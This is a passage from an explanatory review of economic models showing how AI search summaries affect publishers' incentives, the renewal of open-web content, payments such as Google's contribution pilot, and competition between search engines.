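Readers were often better off with the unstable rule, winner-takes-all, because it usually produced the most relevant answers and citations. However, its answers were less relevant when they came entirely from publishers' pages. The linear rule gives publishers little reason to improve, since with five of them even a perfect page can't score above 0.4. Publishers preferred the smoother rules because the scores always add up to 1, so competition can't increase their total and constant rewriting only adds to their costs. Using more pages also made behaviour more stable but the answers less relevant.

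Wu and colleagues' model has the same trade-off, because strict ranking makes publishers compete hard but prevents them from settling on fixed efforts. An engine that smoothed out its rewards to help publishers settle could lose some of that effort. The simulations can't show how much, because they measure relevance only as closeness in meaning, and a publisher can move a page closer to the answer without finding out anything new.

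### What Google pays now

Google has begun to pay some publishers. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* describes a test in which payments depend on how much a publisher's content contributes to AI answers. The test is called the AI contribution pilot and covers products including AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot, according to Schwartz (2026) in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue In AI Contribution*. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, reported in September that Google had been quietly expanding a "pay-per-value" scheme. Google has also acknowledged paying news publishers, with which it has licences, for the delivery and use of content to develop new AI features, according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026).

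Payments in the pilot vary widely, as Schoon (2026) stressed in *Here's how much Google is testing paying web publishers for AI Overview*. Slashdot's *Google Reportedly Tests Paying Publishers For AI Search Results* (2026) cites The Information's report that one publisher earned more than $1 million over a year and another received roughly $50,000 to $60,000. Schwartz, citing the same report, puts the payments at about 0.1% of publishers' advertising revenue. At that rate, the first publisher would need more than $1 billion a year in ad revenue, so the percentage probably doesn't fit every participant.

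Payment by contribution is closest to Keinan and Ben-Porat's scheme, which pays creators in proportion to the quality they share. It is less like Wu and colleagues' payments, which depend on a page's rank in the search results. A fixed licence fee would match neither, because the publisher would receive the same amount for a worse article. Other companies use related methods. YouTube and X share revenue with creators, and the image library Shutterstock sells data to AI developers and, as Chaimanowong describes, divides part of the income among contributors by volume.

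The pilot's payments are far below the levels needed in the models. In the two-publisher example, payments equal 31% of what the publishers earn from clicks. If β = 2, raising publishers' revenue by 0.1% at every rank would raise their effort by 0.1%. The pilot may be more useful to Google as a test of how to measure contributions than as an incentive for publishers.

Payments also can't motivate publishers to improve a page unless they know what a better page would earn. In all these models, publishers know the payment rule exactly. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* that participants find the payments unpredictable and hard to follow from month to month in Search Console, Google's reporting tool for website owners. An editor who can't tell why last month's payment was higher has little reason to spend more on next month's articles,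 even if the average payment is generous.

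## Adding time and the publishers' option to leave

Wu and colleagues' model leaves out time and the publishers' option to withdraw. Peyronnet includes both and treats the open web, meaning the pages that crawlers can read, as a stock that grows when publishers write and shrinks as pages go out of date. The mathematics comes from the economics of fisheries, but a search engine takes away the revenue that pays for new pages rather than removing existing ones, as a fishing boat removes fish.

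### Which publishers leave first

The extraction rate e is the share of a page's value that the engine keeps without sending a visit back. At e = 0 the engine offers ordinary search, and at e = 1 it sends no visits at all. Each publisher has a fixed quality θ between 0 and 1. A publisher that stays open to the crawler earns r(1−e)θ, where r is the revenue that full search traffic brings per unit of quality. A publisher that blocks the crawler gives up this revenue and earns ωθ − κ instead. Here ω is the revenue per unit of quality from subscriptions, licences and direct readers, and κ is a fixed cost of leaving. A publisher therefore stays if

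r(1−e)θ ≥ ωθ − κ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.1, and that publishers' quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At e = 0.5, the best publisher is indifferent, because it earns 0.5 by staying and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by leaving. A publisher of quality 0.5 stays, because it earns 0.25 by staying and only 0.20 by leaving. At e = 0.6, the best publisher leaves, because staying would now earn it only 0.4, and the publisher of quality 0.5 is indifferent. Every publisher of quality above 0.5 has left, so the average quality of those still open has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25.

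In general, nobody leaves until the extraction rate reaches

e_out = 1 − (ω − κ)/r

Above this rate, only publishers with quality of at most κ/(ω − r(1−e)) stay. In the example, the alternatives pay more per unit of quality than search when e is between 0.4 and 0.5, but the difference is too small to cover the cost of leaving. Peyronnet calls this interval the dead zone. If an engine raised its extraction rate slowly, no publishers would leave for some time, and then the best ones would.

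The best publishers leave first because their income from subscriptions and licences grows with quality while the cost of leaving stays the same. If that cost also grew in proportion to quality, all publishers would leave at the same extraction rate. The order could reverse if summaries replaced fewer visits to good pages than to bad ones. For example, a reader can learn the population of Russia from a summary. The same reader may still want to open a long investigation, but the model gives both pages the same e.

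Publishers in the model also have only two options. Since 31 August 2026, Google has given every site a third, which is to withdraw from AI Overviews but keep its ordinary listing. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, found that almost no sites did so in the first eleven weeks.

### How the open web renews itself and ages

Peyronnet measures the volume of the open web, N, in usable content, so an outdated page counts for less than a fresh one. The volume changes according to

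dN/dt = n(e)·N·(1 − N/K) − λ(e)·N

The first term is new content. Its rate is n(e) = π·r(1−e)·μ(e), where μ(e) is the share of publishers still open multiplied by their average quality. The open publishers' revenue is r(1−e)μ(e), and their productivity π converts it into content. Extraction lowers n in two ways, by taking visits from every open publisher and by driving out the best of them. K is the capacity of the web, an upper limit that represents readers' attention and the supply of topics. As N approaches K, the factor 1 − N/K slows growth.

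The second term is content going out of date. Peyronnet assumes the depreciation rate rises with extraction, λ(e) = λ(0) + δe, because durable pages are easiest for an engine to summarize, so a publisher might move from reference articles to live data, interactive tools or social content. The formula exaggerates this effect by applying the higher rate to old pages as well as new ones. An existing article on photosynthesis does not go out of date faster when its publisher starts a live blog.

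Average quality, Q, changes according to

dQ/dt = n(e)·(1 − N/K)·(Q̄(e) − Q)

where Q̄(e) is the average quality of the publishers still open. Depreciation does not appear because it affects good and bad pages equally. Quality moves towards that of the remaining publishers only as fast as they add new pages. Once the volume has settled, new content arrives at the depreciation rate. If that is 7.5% a year, half of any quality gap remains after about nine years. An archive can therefore hide the loss of the best publishers for a long time. In reality the archive would offer less protection, because a publisher that blocks a crawler can block it from old articles too.

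### The erosion threshold

When N is far below K, the factor 1 − N/K is close to 1, and the volume grows at a rate of about n(e) − λ(e). If n is larger than λ, a small web grows until it reaches

N* = K(1 − λ(e)/n(e))

If n is smaller than λ, the web shrinks whatever its current size, and its volume tends to zero. The erosion threshold e* is the extraction rate at which n(e*) = λ(e*). If new content outpaces depreciation at e = 0, exactly one such rate exists, because n falls to zero as e rises to 1, while λ increases.

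In the example, π = 0.4 and λ(e) = 0.05 + 0.05e. If no publishers leave, n(e) = 0.2(1−e). Above e = 0.5, some publishers leave and n(e) becomes 0.002(1−e)/(e−0.4)². Setting this equal to λ(e) gives e* ≈ 0.513.

| Extraction rate e | Publishers still open | Their average quality | Renewal n | Depreciation λ | Long-run volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 75% of K |
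| 0.37 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.126 | 0.069 | 46% of K |
| 0.50 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.075 | 25% of K |
| 0.51 | 91% | 0.45 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 7% of K |
| 0.52 | 83% | 0.42 | 0.067 | 0.076 | 0 |

Most of the damage up to an extraction level of e = 0.5 comes from lost revenue. After that, a tiny increase in extraction is enough to destroy the web. Between 0.50 and 0.51, the best 9% of publishers leave, who account for 17% of the revenue that pays for new content.

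Removing parts of the model shows how much each contributes to the threshold:

| Effects of extraction included | Erosion threshold e* |
|---|---|
| Lost revenue only | 0.75 |
| Lost revenue and faster ageing | 0.60 |
| Lost revenue and departures | 0.54 |
| All three | 0.51 |

Departures matter most here because the cost of leaving, κ, is only 0.1. In Peyronnet's own numerical illustration, κ is 0.3, publishers are three times as productive, and extraction speeds up ageing twice as much. Departures then start at 0.70, and the threshold is about 0.74. Neither set of numbers comes from data, so the thresholds show how the parts of the model interact but are weak evidence of how close the real web is to collapse.

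### An impatient and a patient engine

Peyronnet gives the engine a payoff of e·Q̄(e)·N, which is the quality of the answers it can deliver from the current web. An impatient engine maximizes this payoff at every moment and takes the volume N as given. Up to e = 0.5, no publishers leave and average quality stays at 0.5, so the payoff rises with e. Above 0.5, the best publishers leave and average quality falls. At e = 0.6 average quality is 0.25, so the payoff per unit of volume is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, compared with 0.25 at e = 0.5. The impatient engine therefore picks e = 0.5, and the volume eventually settles at a quarter of the web's capacity.

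A patient engine maximizes the long-run payoff, e·Q̄(e)·N*. In the example this means maximizing

0.5e × (1 − 0.25(1+e)/(1−e))

The best rate solves 5e² − 10e + 3 = 0, which gives e ≈ 0.37. The web then settles at about 46% of capacity, and the engine's long-run payoff is 35% higher than the impatient engine's.

Peyronnet's patient engine prefers a permanent rate of 0.37 to one of 0.5 only because it averages its payoff over an infinite horizon, so profit in the first three decades has no effect on its choice. Suppose the rates in the example are yearly and both engines start with the web at 75% of capacity, its level under ordinary search. After ten years, the volume is 52% of capacity with the impatient engine and 59% with the patient one. The impatient engine still earns more at that point, because it takes a larger share of a web that is only a little smaller, and it stays ahead for about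 31 years. An engine that discounts future profit by 5% a year would prefer the rate of 0.5. A company can therefore plan decades ahead and still behave much like the impatient engine.

An impatient engine can also drive the web to extinction. If productivity π is 0.28 instead of 0.4, the threshold falls to about 0.47. The impatient engine still chooses 0.5, because its payoff doesn't depend on how much new content publishers can afford. Renewal is then 0.070 and depreciation 0.075, so the web shrinks towards zero. A patient engine would choose about 0.27 and keep 37% of capacity.

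No publisher leaves in this collapse, and average quality stays at 0.5. Publishers stay open to the crawler because their other sources of income are no better, but they can't afford to replace content that goes out of date. An engine that monitored only departures and average quality would get no warning. The web also shrinks slowly, from 64% of capacity at the start to 17% after 50 years and 9% after 100. If the engine returned to ordinary search in year 50, the web would need another 36 years to recover nine-tenths of its original volume. Recovery is always possible in the equation, but newspapers that have closed may not reopen.

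Easier departures can protect the web from an impatient engine. If leaving costs 0.05 instead of 0.1, the best publishers leave at e = 0.45, so the impatient engine stops there and the web settles at 34% of capacity rather than 25%. This only works if the engine knows where departures begin. If it stayed at e = 0.5, half of the publishers would leave and the web would die out. Peyronnet warns that a lower cost of leaving speeds up departures and degrades what the crawler can reach, which is true at any fixed extraction rate above the point where departures begin.

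### What readers and the engine would prefer

Readers may want more extraction today than is good for them later. Peyronnet assumes that, whatever the state of the web, they prefer a direct answer to a visit. Suppose a unit of content is worth 1 to a reader as an answer and 0.5 as a visit. In the example with π = 0.4, the extraction rate that serves readers best in the long run is about 0.11. The best rate for readers and the engine together is 0.27. Both are below the patient engine's 0.37, because the engine ignores the value that readers get from the visits it replaces.

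A search engine can test a fuller summary by showing it to one group of readers and comparing their satisfaction with that of another group. Both groups use the same web, so the group with the fuller summary is more satisfied each time, and the test doesn't measure the loss of pages that publishers will no longer write. Peyronnet points out that a search engine or regulator that followed such measurements would push extraction past the threshold.

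For long-run profit, the more important defect is that the engine's own payoff is zero at e = 0, as though ordinary search earned nothing. Some extraction is therefore always profitable, and the model can't be used to decide whether an engine should introduce AI summaries at all. To fix this, suppose a unit of content earns the engine 1 when it appears in an answer and 0.6 when readers reach it through an ordinary link. With π = 0.4, an extraction rate of 0.5 then raises the engine's profit by 33% at first but lowers it by 56% once the web has shrunk. A patient engine would choose no extraction. If ordinary links earned less than 0.6, it would choose some, and its long-run profit would rise. As in Wu and colleagues' model, an early gain can turn into a long-run loss, but here the cause is fewer pages rather than less effort on each one.

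### Lost visits as lost information

Chan's AI platform undervalues future content and so sends publishers too few visits. This can make information that is expensive to produce "subcritical", a term for a nuclear chain reaction that dies out because each event triggers fewer than one new event on average. For the web, it would mean that visits to today's pages bring in too little money to fully replace them, which corresponds to n < λ in Peyronnet's model. Chan shows that this can happen even when publishers are truthful, the AI's answers are accurate and users are rational, so better fact-checking of summaries would not prevent it.

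The platform sends publishers too few readers when it counts only part of the value of the content they would later produce. Suppose that sending more readers would cost it $1 million in advertising this year and lead to new content worth $1.5 million. If the platform counts only 60% of that later value, it sees a benefit of $0.9 million and keeps the readers. It might count only part of the value because its managers answer for this year's results, or because rivals can use the same content. Peyronnet finds that competition between engines pushes extraction up towards the threshold.

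The engine also uses visits to judge which sources are good, and it loses this information as visits decline. Suppose readers are satisfied by 60% of visits to one health site and 50% of visits to another. With 1,000 visits to each, the engine will almost certainly identify the better site. With 50 visits to each, the worse one appears better about one time in eight. Conventional search then ranks pages less reliably, readers turn to AI answers more often, and visits fall again. Chan describes this loop as a way the damage can reinforce itself.

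The loop would also weaken the competition in Wu and colleagues' model, because publishers would gain less from small improvements that the engine no longer detected. A summary could therefore reduce publishers' effort even when their remaining traffic was still worth competing for.

### Replacing the revenue and the measurement

Chan argues that a lasting fix has to replace both the revenue and the information that lost visits used to provide. To replace the revenue, Chan proposes a "visitor-replacement royalty". For the recipe site from the first section, a royalty of two cents for each of the 8,000 extra visits that the summary prevented would add $160 to the $240 that a retested dish still earned. The total of $400 would exceed the $300 cost of the test.

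The royalty has this effect only if it rises when the page improves. A payment based on last year's traffic would pay the owner whether or not anyone tested the recipe. The engine also has to estimate how many people would have visited without the summary. It could withhold summaries from a small random sample of searches to find out, which would also produce some of the missing evidence about sources.

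Chan adds audited provenance, meaning checks on where the information in an answer came from, and "human-information audits". With royalties alone, it would be harder to tell who deserves the money. The last proposal is extra compensation for "keystone" topics, a term that presumably comes from ecology, where the loss of a keystone species harms many others. Basic medical research could plausibly qualify, since many other health pages rely on it. Somebody would have to decide which topics qualify, and publishers would have a financial interest in that decision.

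Peyronnet suggests that an engine can lower e directly by sending more visits back to publishers or by giving an incomplete answer that leaves the full data on the publisher's page. It can do either without anyone else's agreement. It can also raise n by paying publishers in proportion to their output of new content. In the example that ended in extinction, publishers' productivity was 0.28, and anything above 0.30 would have saved the web at the same extraction rate. A licence that pays for an existing archive raises n only if the publisher spends the money on new work.

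Publishers can also charge crawlers for access. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) describes two existing systems for this, Cloudflare's Pay-Per-Crawl marketplace and an Amazon service for AI traffic. It also argues that a price per article or page no longer fits a product that uses individual facts and comments, though these are hard to price. In Peyronnet's model, access fees keep the best publishers open for longer but don't necessarily help the web renew itself. Suppose that in the example with π = 0.4 the impatient engine pays publishers 0.1 per unit of quality. It can then raise e to 0.6 before any publisher leaves. Publishers' total revenue is the same as at e = 0.5 without the fee, so they produce no more than before. Because content also ages faster, the web settles at 20% of capacity instead of 25%.

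Peyronnet also suggests collective bargaining, because one publisher's departure would hardly affect the engine, but a joint departure would. A legally enforceable version of robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may read on a site, would let a publisher set conditions for access instead of choosing between free access and none. The model doesn't include that option, so it can't show how well this would work.

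### Which results depend on the equations

For an erosion threshold to exist, it is enough that depreciation never falls as extraction increases. Depreciation does not have to rise linearly and can even be constant, as the table of separate effects showed. The exact shape of the growth curve is not essential either. If the factor 1 − N/K became 1 − (N/K)², the threshold in the main example would still be 0.513, because both factors are close to 1 when the web is small. But the long-run volume at e = 0.5 would be 50% of capacity instead of 25%, so predictions about how much of the web survives are much less robust than the threshold.

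Extinction requires that new content depend on the amount of existing content. This assumption is natural for fish, since new fish come from existing ones. It is partly true of the web, where a site's existing pages attract the readers whose visits fund new pages. But if half of all recipe sites closed, demand for recipes would not fall by half, and the remaining sites would gain readers. The factor 1 − N/K accounts for some of this effect, but the growth rate cannot exceed n(e), however few pages are left to share the audience.

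Suppose instead that new content depends on revenue per unit of quality as before, but not on the volume already there. If the web again starts at 75% of capacity, it settles at 25% when e = 0.5 and at about 5% when e = 0.6. The volume at which it settles keeps falling as extraction rises, but no threshold separates survival from extinction, and the volume reaches zero only when the engine sends no visits.

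Content that doesn't depend on search revenue, such as volunteers' Wikipedia articles, government statistics and companies' descriptions of their own products, also prevents extinction. If such sources add 1% of capacity a year (about a third of what publishers produced annually before extraction), the web in the π = 0.28 case settles at 34% of capacity instead of dying out. So for many topics, a smaller web with a different mix of authors is more realistic than an empty one. The extinction result is more relevant to local news, which has fewer volunteers and goes out of date within days.

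Some assumptions might make the model too optimistic. If readers gave up browsing once the open web became too thin, growth would slow at low volumes instead of speeding up. The web could then collapse below Peyronnet's threshold, and a later cut in extraction might not revive it.

In other models, long-run failure arises through different mechanisms. In the continuous-time model of *Market Design for AI* (2026), an AI model can fail in a badly designed market even if its developer constantly acquires fresh data from human creators. The paper proposes an intermediary that negotiates for creators and divides royalties among them. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), AI weakens people's incentive to learn, which can cause collective knowledge to collapse. Welfare is generally highest when AI agents are only moderately accurate, while better ways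 of pooling human knowledge always raise it. Neither mechanism depends on websites losing advertising revenue. Peyronnet cites a counterexample by J. S. Gans, in which AI takes over easy tasks and training on users' contributions can raise overall quality. Collapse is therefore possible under several sets of assumptions, but the use of AI does not by itself imply it.

### Collapse compared with a lasting loss of quality

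In Wu and colleagues' model, the web can't collapse while any attention remains, because no publisher ever leaves or needs last year's income to pay for this year's effort. With β = 2, equal publishers' effort falls by 50% if a summary takes half of the attention at every rank, and by 52% if it takes 52%. With the numbers used above, the same change in Peyronnet's extraction rate, from 0.50 to 0.52, takes the web from a quarter of its capacity to nothing. (The two measures are not identical, because e also stands for the value the engine keeps and the pressure publishers respond to.)

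The difference affects how much harm a mistake would do. In the first model, an engine that kept too many readers could learn this from experience and adjust, losing some profit in the meantime. In the second, the engine would need to know roughly where the threshold was before reaching it, and a policy that worked at one extraction rate could fail at a slightly higher one.

The damage also differs between the models. In Wu and colleagues' model, publishers stay and write worse pages. In Peyronnet's, publishers never change their own quality, so the damage consists of fewer new pages, faster ageing and fewer publishers. A researcher who graded only articles from newspapers that were still open might find no decline even as the web shrank, while counting pages alone could miss a general fall in effort.

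## Adding rival engines, advertising and other sources of content

A search engine may show AI summaries even if it expects them to lower its long-run profit, because if it withdrew them, rival engines would still answer questions from the same pages and publishers would still lose visits. *The challenge of AI encroachment into online search and advertising* (2025), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, describes AI answer services as new competition for Google, especially on complex questions that a list of links handles badly. Search engines have responded by switching between links and answers on the same page, depending on the query.

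### Why each engine answers directly

Peyronnet extends the model of the open web to m engines. Readers divide their searches equally among them, each engine sets its own extraction rate, and publishers respond to the average rate. Engine i, with the rate ei, has the long-run payoff

(1/m) × ei × Φ(average rate)

where Φ is the long-run value of the open web, its volume times its average quality. In Peyronnet's numerical illustration, Φ(x) = 1/2 − (1 + 2x)/(24(1 − x)) for average rates x up to 0.7.

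Suppose two engines can each choose a rate of 0.5 or 0.6. If both choose 0.5, Φ is 0.333 and each earns 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.333 = 0.083. The table gives one engine's payoff in thousandths.

| | The other engine chooses 0.5 | The other engine chooses 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| This engine chooses 0.5 | 83 | 76 |
| This engine chooses 0.6 | 92 | 81 |

Each engine earns more at 0.6 whatever the other does, so both choose it and end up with 81 instead of 83. The web shrinks from 67% of its capacity to 54%. An engine that returned to 0.5 alone would fall to 76, because it would give up some income to preserve content that its rival also uses. So even if summaries lower long-run profit, as Wu and colleagues find, an engine wouldn't necessarily gain by dropping them.

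This game assumes that readers never change engines, which leaves out probably the strongest motive for answering directly. If an engine attracts 60% of searches when it alone offers fuller answers, it earns 108 and its rival earns 60. The gain from being the only engine with fuller answers then roughly triples, and the loss from being the only one without them more than quadruples.

### What happens as engines are added

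When all m engines have the same rate e, one engine that raises its rate slightly earns more from each of its searches. The average rate rises by only 1/m as much, so the engine bears little of the damage. Gain and loss balance when

mΦ(e) + eΦ′(e) = 0

where Φ′ is the change in the web's value per unit of extraction, a negative number. Adding engines makes the first term larger, so the balance moves to a higher rate.

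Peyronnet proves that under a concavity condition there is exactly one equilibrium in which all engines choose the same rate and the web survives. As engines are added, the rate never falls and converges to the erosion threshold, while the engines' total payoff converges to zero. Fisheries economics has the same result for waters open to everyone, where competing boats eventually use up all the profit. In Peyronnet's illustration, where the threshold is about 0.738, the equilibrium changes as follows.

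| Number of engines | Extraction rate | Volume of the open web | Total payoff of all engines (one engine = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.537 | 63% of capacity | 100 |
| 2 | 0.615 | 52% | 95 |
| 5 | 0.690 | 36% | 74 |
| 6 to 17 | 0.700 | 33% | 69 |
| 20 | 0.704 | 30% | 62 |
| 50 | 0.724 | 14% | 28 |

The rate stays at 0.700 for a while because the best publishers start to leave there, which makes any further increase much more costly.

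The concavity condition means that each further unit of extraction destroys at least as much of the web's value as the one before. Peyronnet's other assumptions don't guarantee this. It fails in the previous section's main example, where publishers lose only 0.1 by leaving, because the first departures do the most damage. Extraction can still settle at about 0.44 with two engines, compared with 0.37 with one, so the incentive to extract more doesn't depend on the condition. But without it, the theorem doesn't guarantee a single equilibrium or a steady approach to the threshold.

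All the engines in the theorem are patient. In Peyronnet's illustration, three impatient engines are enough to make full extraction the only equilibrium with equal rates, and the web dies out. Patient engines can also get stuck at full extraction. If one of four such engines went back to ordinary search, the average rate would fall only to 0.75, which is still above the threshold, so no engine can revive the web alone.

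Peyronnet points out that when search engines differ in size, their market shares matter more than their number. Suppose one engine has 90% of searches, roughly Google's share, and a rival has 10%. With the same numbers, the small engine does best to extract everything, because its choice hardly affects the web. The large engine lowers its rate to 0.512. The average, weighted by market share, is 0.561, much closer to the 0.537 of a single engine than to the 0.615 of two equal ones. In this model, a few small AI answer services would therefore do less damage than splitting Google's search business into equal competitors.

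In the model, a publisher's content is open to all engines or to none. In practice, publishers can block one crawler and admit another, and some sell licences. An engine with an exclusive licence would keep the whole benefit of the content it paid for, which would weaken its incentive to overextract.

### Whether competition helps readers

In Peyronnet's model, competition between engines harms readers in the long run. The welfare theorem generalizes the previous section's example, in which readers preferred answers to visits but the best extraction rate for them was still lower than a patient engine would choose. Under the same concavity condition, the best rate for readers is at most the best rate for readers and engines together, which is at most the rate a single patient engine would choose. Competing engines choose a rate at least as high as the single engine's. If visits have no value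 to readers, the first three rates are equal. Including publishers' income can only lower the best rate for society.

The size of the loss depends on how much readers value a visit. If they again value it half as much as an answer, readers in Peyronnet's illustration end up 5% better off in the long run with a single patient engine than with ordinary search, but 9% worse off with two equal engines. If both engines had to keep to a rate of 0.537, each would earn about 6% more than in their competitive equilibrium, and readers would gain 15%.

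No engine can reach this outcome by cutting only its own rate. Peyronnet argues that paying publishers isn't enough either, because each engine still has an incentive to extract value that the others' payments preserve. Competitors would have to agree on a common limit, or a regulator would have to set one. The case for a common limit is weaker than it looks from these percentages, since the model leaves out benefits of competition such as better answers and fewer ads.

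### Revenue from ads and subscriptions

The models by Peyronnet and by Wu and colleagues both treat revenue very simply. A real search engine's profit depends on how many searches it handles, how much advertisers pay per search and how much each AI answer costs to generate.

Whether summaries are profitable can depend on competition as much as on how useful they are. Suppose an engine handles 1,000 searches, and 200 of them carry ads that earn 25 cents each, for a total of $50. Summaries for the other 800 cost 0.2 cents each, for a total of $1.60, and earn no ad revenue. They are still worth showing if more than 3.2% of readers would otherwise take all their searches to a rival. If readers had no alternative, the engine would lose money on the same summaries unless the summaries made people search more.

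*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* models the engine's revenue in more detail. For each query from a reader who doesn't subscribe, the engine chooses between an AI answer with ads and one without. The reader then uses the answer or turns to an alternative, such as a rival engine. Using ad-free answers makes readers more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while repeated ads make them more likely to leave permanently.

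The best policy is a cutoff rule. The engine should show ads if

expected ad revenue now ≥ discount factor × (future value of the reader after an ad-free answer − future value after an answer with ads)

For example, suppose the engine expects $2.00 in future revenue from a reader after an ad-free answer and $1.95 after one with ads. With a discount factor of 0.95, showing the ads costs the engine 4.75 cents in future revenue. It should therefore omit ads that would earn 1 cent in an answer about cooking rice, but include ads that would earn 50 cents in an answer about mortgages. Readers who dislike ads more should see fewer of them. Readers close to subscribing should also see fewer ads if the subscription price is high or free answers are expensive to generate.

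Rivals reduce what ads earn because fewer readers use the answer. If a reader is equally likely to use it or go elsewhere, improving the alternative by 0.5 on the model's utility scale lowers the chance of use from 50% to 38%, and expected ad revenue falls by a quarter. The paper concludes that competition pushes engines towards ad-free answers. Its proof assumes that the long-term benefit of offering ad-free answers does not shrink when rivals improve, but it could, because rivals make readers less likely to use those answers too. The paper's simulations show no clear shift towards ad-free answers. The best policy gave them to non-subscribers 84% of the time under stronger competition and 86% under weaker competition. Stronger competition lowered the engine's payoff by about 14%.

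The main simulation follows 500 readers over 20 periods. Showing ads every time brought in money early but drove readers away, and switching to ad-free answers later did not fully make up for the loss. In further runs with 300 readers under eight market conditions, the best policy earned 3.7 to 9.2 units, while showing ads every time earned 0.8 to 1.8.

Subscriptions explain much of this gap. The simulated subscribers never cancel, so at a discount factor of 0.95 each one is worth 20 periods of profit. Under the best policy, between 43% and 95% of readers eventually subscribe, which would be an unusually high share for a web service that people can use for free. The simulations are therefore more relevant to a chatbot company that sells subscriptions than to Google Search.

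The engine earned more when ads were less profitable (7.2 units against 3.9), but the paper's explanation, that the engine then gave up less by leaving ads out, doesn't fit its own figures. A policy of never showing ads had an even larger gap (7.0 against 2.3), though it earned nothing from ads in either case. The difference must come from the simulated readers' behavior, since far fewer subscribed when their queries were attractive to advertisers.

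The framework has no publishers, so the quality of its answers doesn't depend on whether anyone still funds the pages behind them. Its long-run effects come from readers' habits, while those in the models of Wu and colleagues and Peyronnet come from the supply of content. The two could interact. If publishers cut back and answers got worse, each ad-free answer would win less loyalty from readers, and the cutoff rule would favour more ads.

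### Volunteers and harder questions

In the models that predict the worst outcomes, publishers fund content with revenue from visits. In *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, Gans (2024) instead considers people who contribute to a public good for their own reasons, and finds that AI can raise overall quality. An AI trained on their contributions produces similar ones, which gives people more reason to make contributions that take more effort.

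Suppose a volunteer on a question-and-answer site gets satisfaction worth 10 from answering a question that nobody else has answered. The effort offsets 2 of that for an easy question and 7 for a hard one, so the volunteer picks the easy one. If AI already answers the easy question, the volunteer still gets a net benefit of 3 from answering the hard one, and the site gains a new answer.

The change of sign comes from the assumption that AI doesn't take away the contributor's reward. That assumption fits Wikipedia's editors better than a newspaper. Even a volunteer would stop contributing if the hard question took 12 units of effort. Gans finds that explicit incentives for contributions bring a lower return in this setting, so payments of the kind Wu and colleagues recommend could be poor value on sites written by volunteers.

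### Cheaper content and pooled knowledge

Krasowski's (2026) *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online* studies commercial creators and reaches a mixed result. In the model, readers choose between a chatbot and the web. Each creator has a random level of quality, usually modest but occasionally excellent, and publishes only if the expected visits cover a fixed cost. AI takes readers away but also makes content cheaper to produce.

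If AI takes a fraction a of readers and lowers creators' costs by a fraction η, the number of creators is multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − η). The supply of content therefore grows only if costs fall by a larger percentage than visits. When AI takes 20% of readers, a 10% fall in costs leaves 11% fewer creators, while a 30% fall leaves 14% more.

The quality that readers get follows a different pattern. Krasowski proves that improving a weak AI lowers it at first and that a sufficiently strong AI raises it above the level without AI. In an example with 20 creators and no fall in costs, quality is 0.7% lower when AI has 2% of readers but 51% higher when it has 20%, although a fifth of the creators have by then disappeared. (The example uses a shape parameter of 3 for the distribution of quality and a taste parameter of 1.)

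This large gain depends on how the AI combines its sources. In the example, the summary's quality is proportional to the total quality of all pages, so 20 equally good pages that repeat the same fact help it 20 times as much as one. Wu and colleagues use the average instead, so those 20 pages would make the summary no better than one would. Adding up sources makes sense when each page has a different piece of the answer, as reviews of a hotel might. It greatly overstates how much the AI can learn from a news story that 20 sites have copied from one reporter.

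Creators in Krasowski's model also can't respond to lost visits by lowering the quality of their work. The weakest leave first because they attract too few readers to cover their costs, so the average quality of the remaining pages rises. In Peyronnet's model, by contrast, the best publishers leave first. A weak AI lowers quality in Krasowski's formula only because some readers choose it over better pages.

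### A platform that needs many creators

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Content Creation, and Platforms*, Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas model a search engine that summarizes creators' content and also sells tools to software developers. Creators enter the market as long as they can cover their costs. Summaries take part of their revenue, so fewer enter. Readers then have less variety and face a higher effective price for content, which they pay by putting up with ads.

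The platform still doesn't capture everything, because developers pay more when the content is more varied. Suppose readers' attention is worth 100 in total, and 100 creators can cover their costs when there are no summaries. If summaries leave n creators in the market, the platform has captured 100 − n of the revenue. If developers pay 10√n, its profit is

100 − n + 10√n

which is highest at n = 25. The platform earns 125, compared with 100 if it shows no summaries or drives out every creator. Without the developers it would gain by capturing as much as possible, since the total value of readers' attention in this model doesn't fall when content becomes less varied. Developers' payments are thus the assumption that prevents collapse.

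If developers paid twice as much, the platform would do best with all 100 creators and no summaries. This case, which follows from Katsamakas and Sanchez-Cartas's own profit function, is an exception to their conclusion that a platform always has an incentive to summarize. The function also implies that stronger copyright protection would lead to more summaries, because a platform that has to pay more to keep each creator wants fewer of them. They conclude instead that stronger protection would limit summaries. The basic result, that capturing more revenue leaves fewer creators, doesn't depend on either conclusion.

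### The models side by side

The table compares models in which the AI system draws on other people's content with the advertising model, which has no publishers. A dash means that the model does not cover that question.

| Model | Who chooses | What publishers can do | How the engine earns | Effect on quality | Effect on the engine's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Publishers, one engine | Change their effort | In proportion to user welfare | Falls, but payments can raise it | Up or down at first; lower later in all tested cases without targeted support |
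| Peyronnet | Publishers, one or more engines | Stay open or block crawlers | Keeps value from the open web | Falls once the best publishers leave | Highest at moderate extraction; tends to zero with many engines |
| Keinan and Ben-Porat | Creators, one platform | Change quality or withhold content | Keeps part of the AI's revenue | Falls if the creators' share is small | Depends on the creators' share |
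| *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* | Readers, one engine | – | Ads and subscriptions | – | Highest when ads depend on the reader and the query |
| Gans | Volunteer contributors | Choose easier or harder contributions | – | Rises | – |
| Krasowski | Creators, readers | Enter or stay out | – | Falls with weak AI, rises with strong AI | – |
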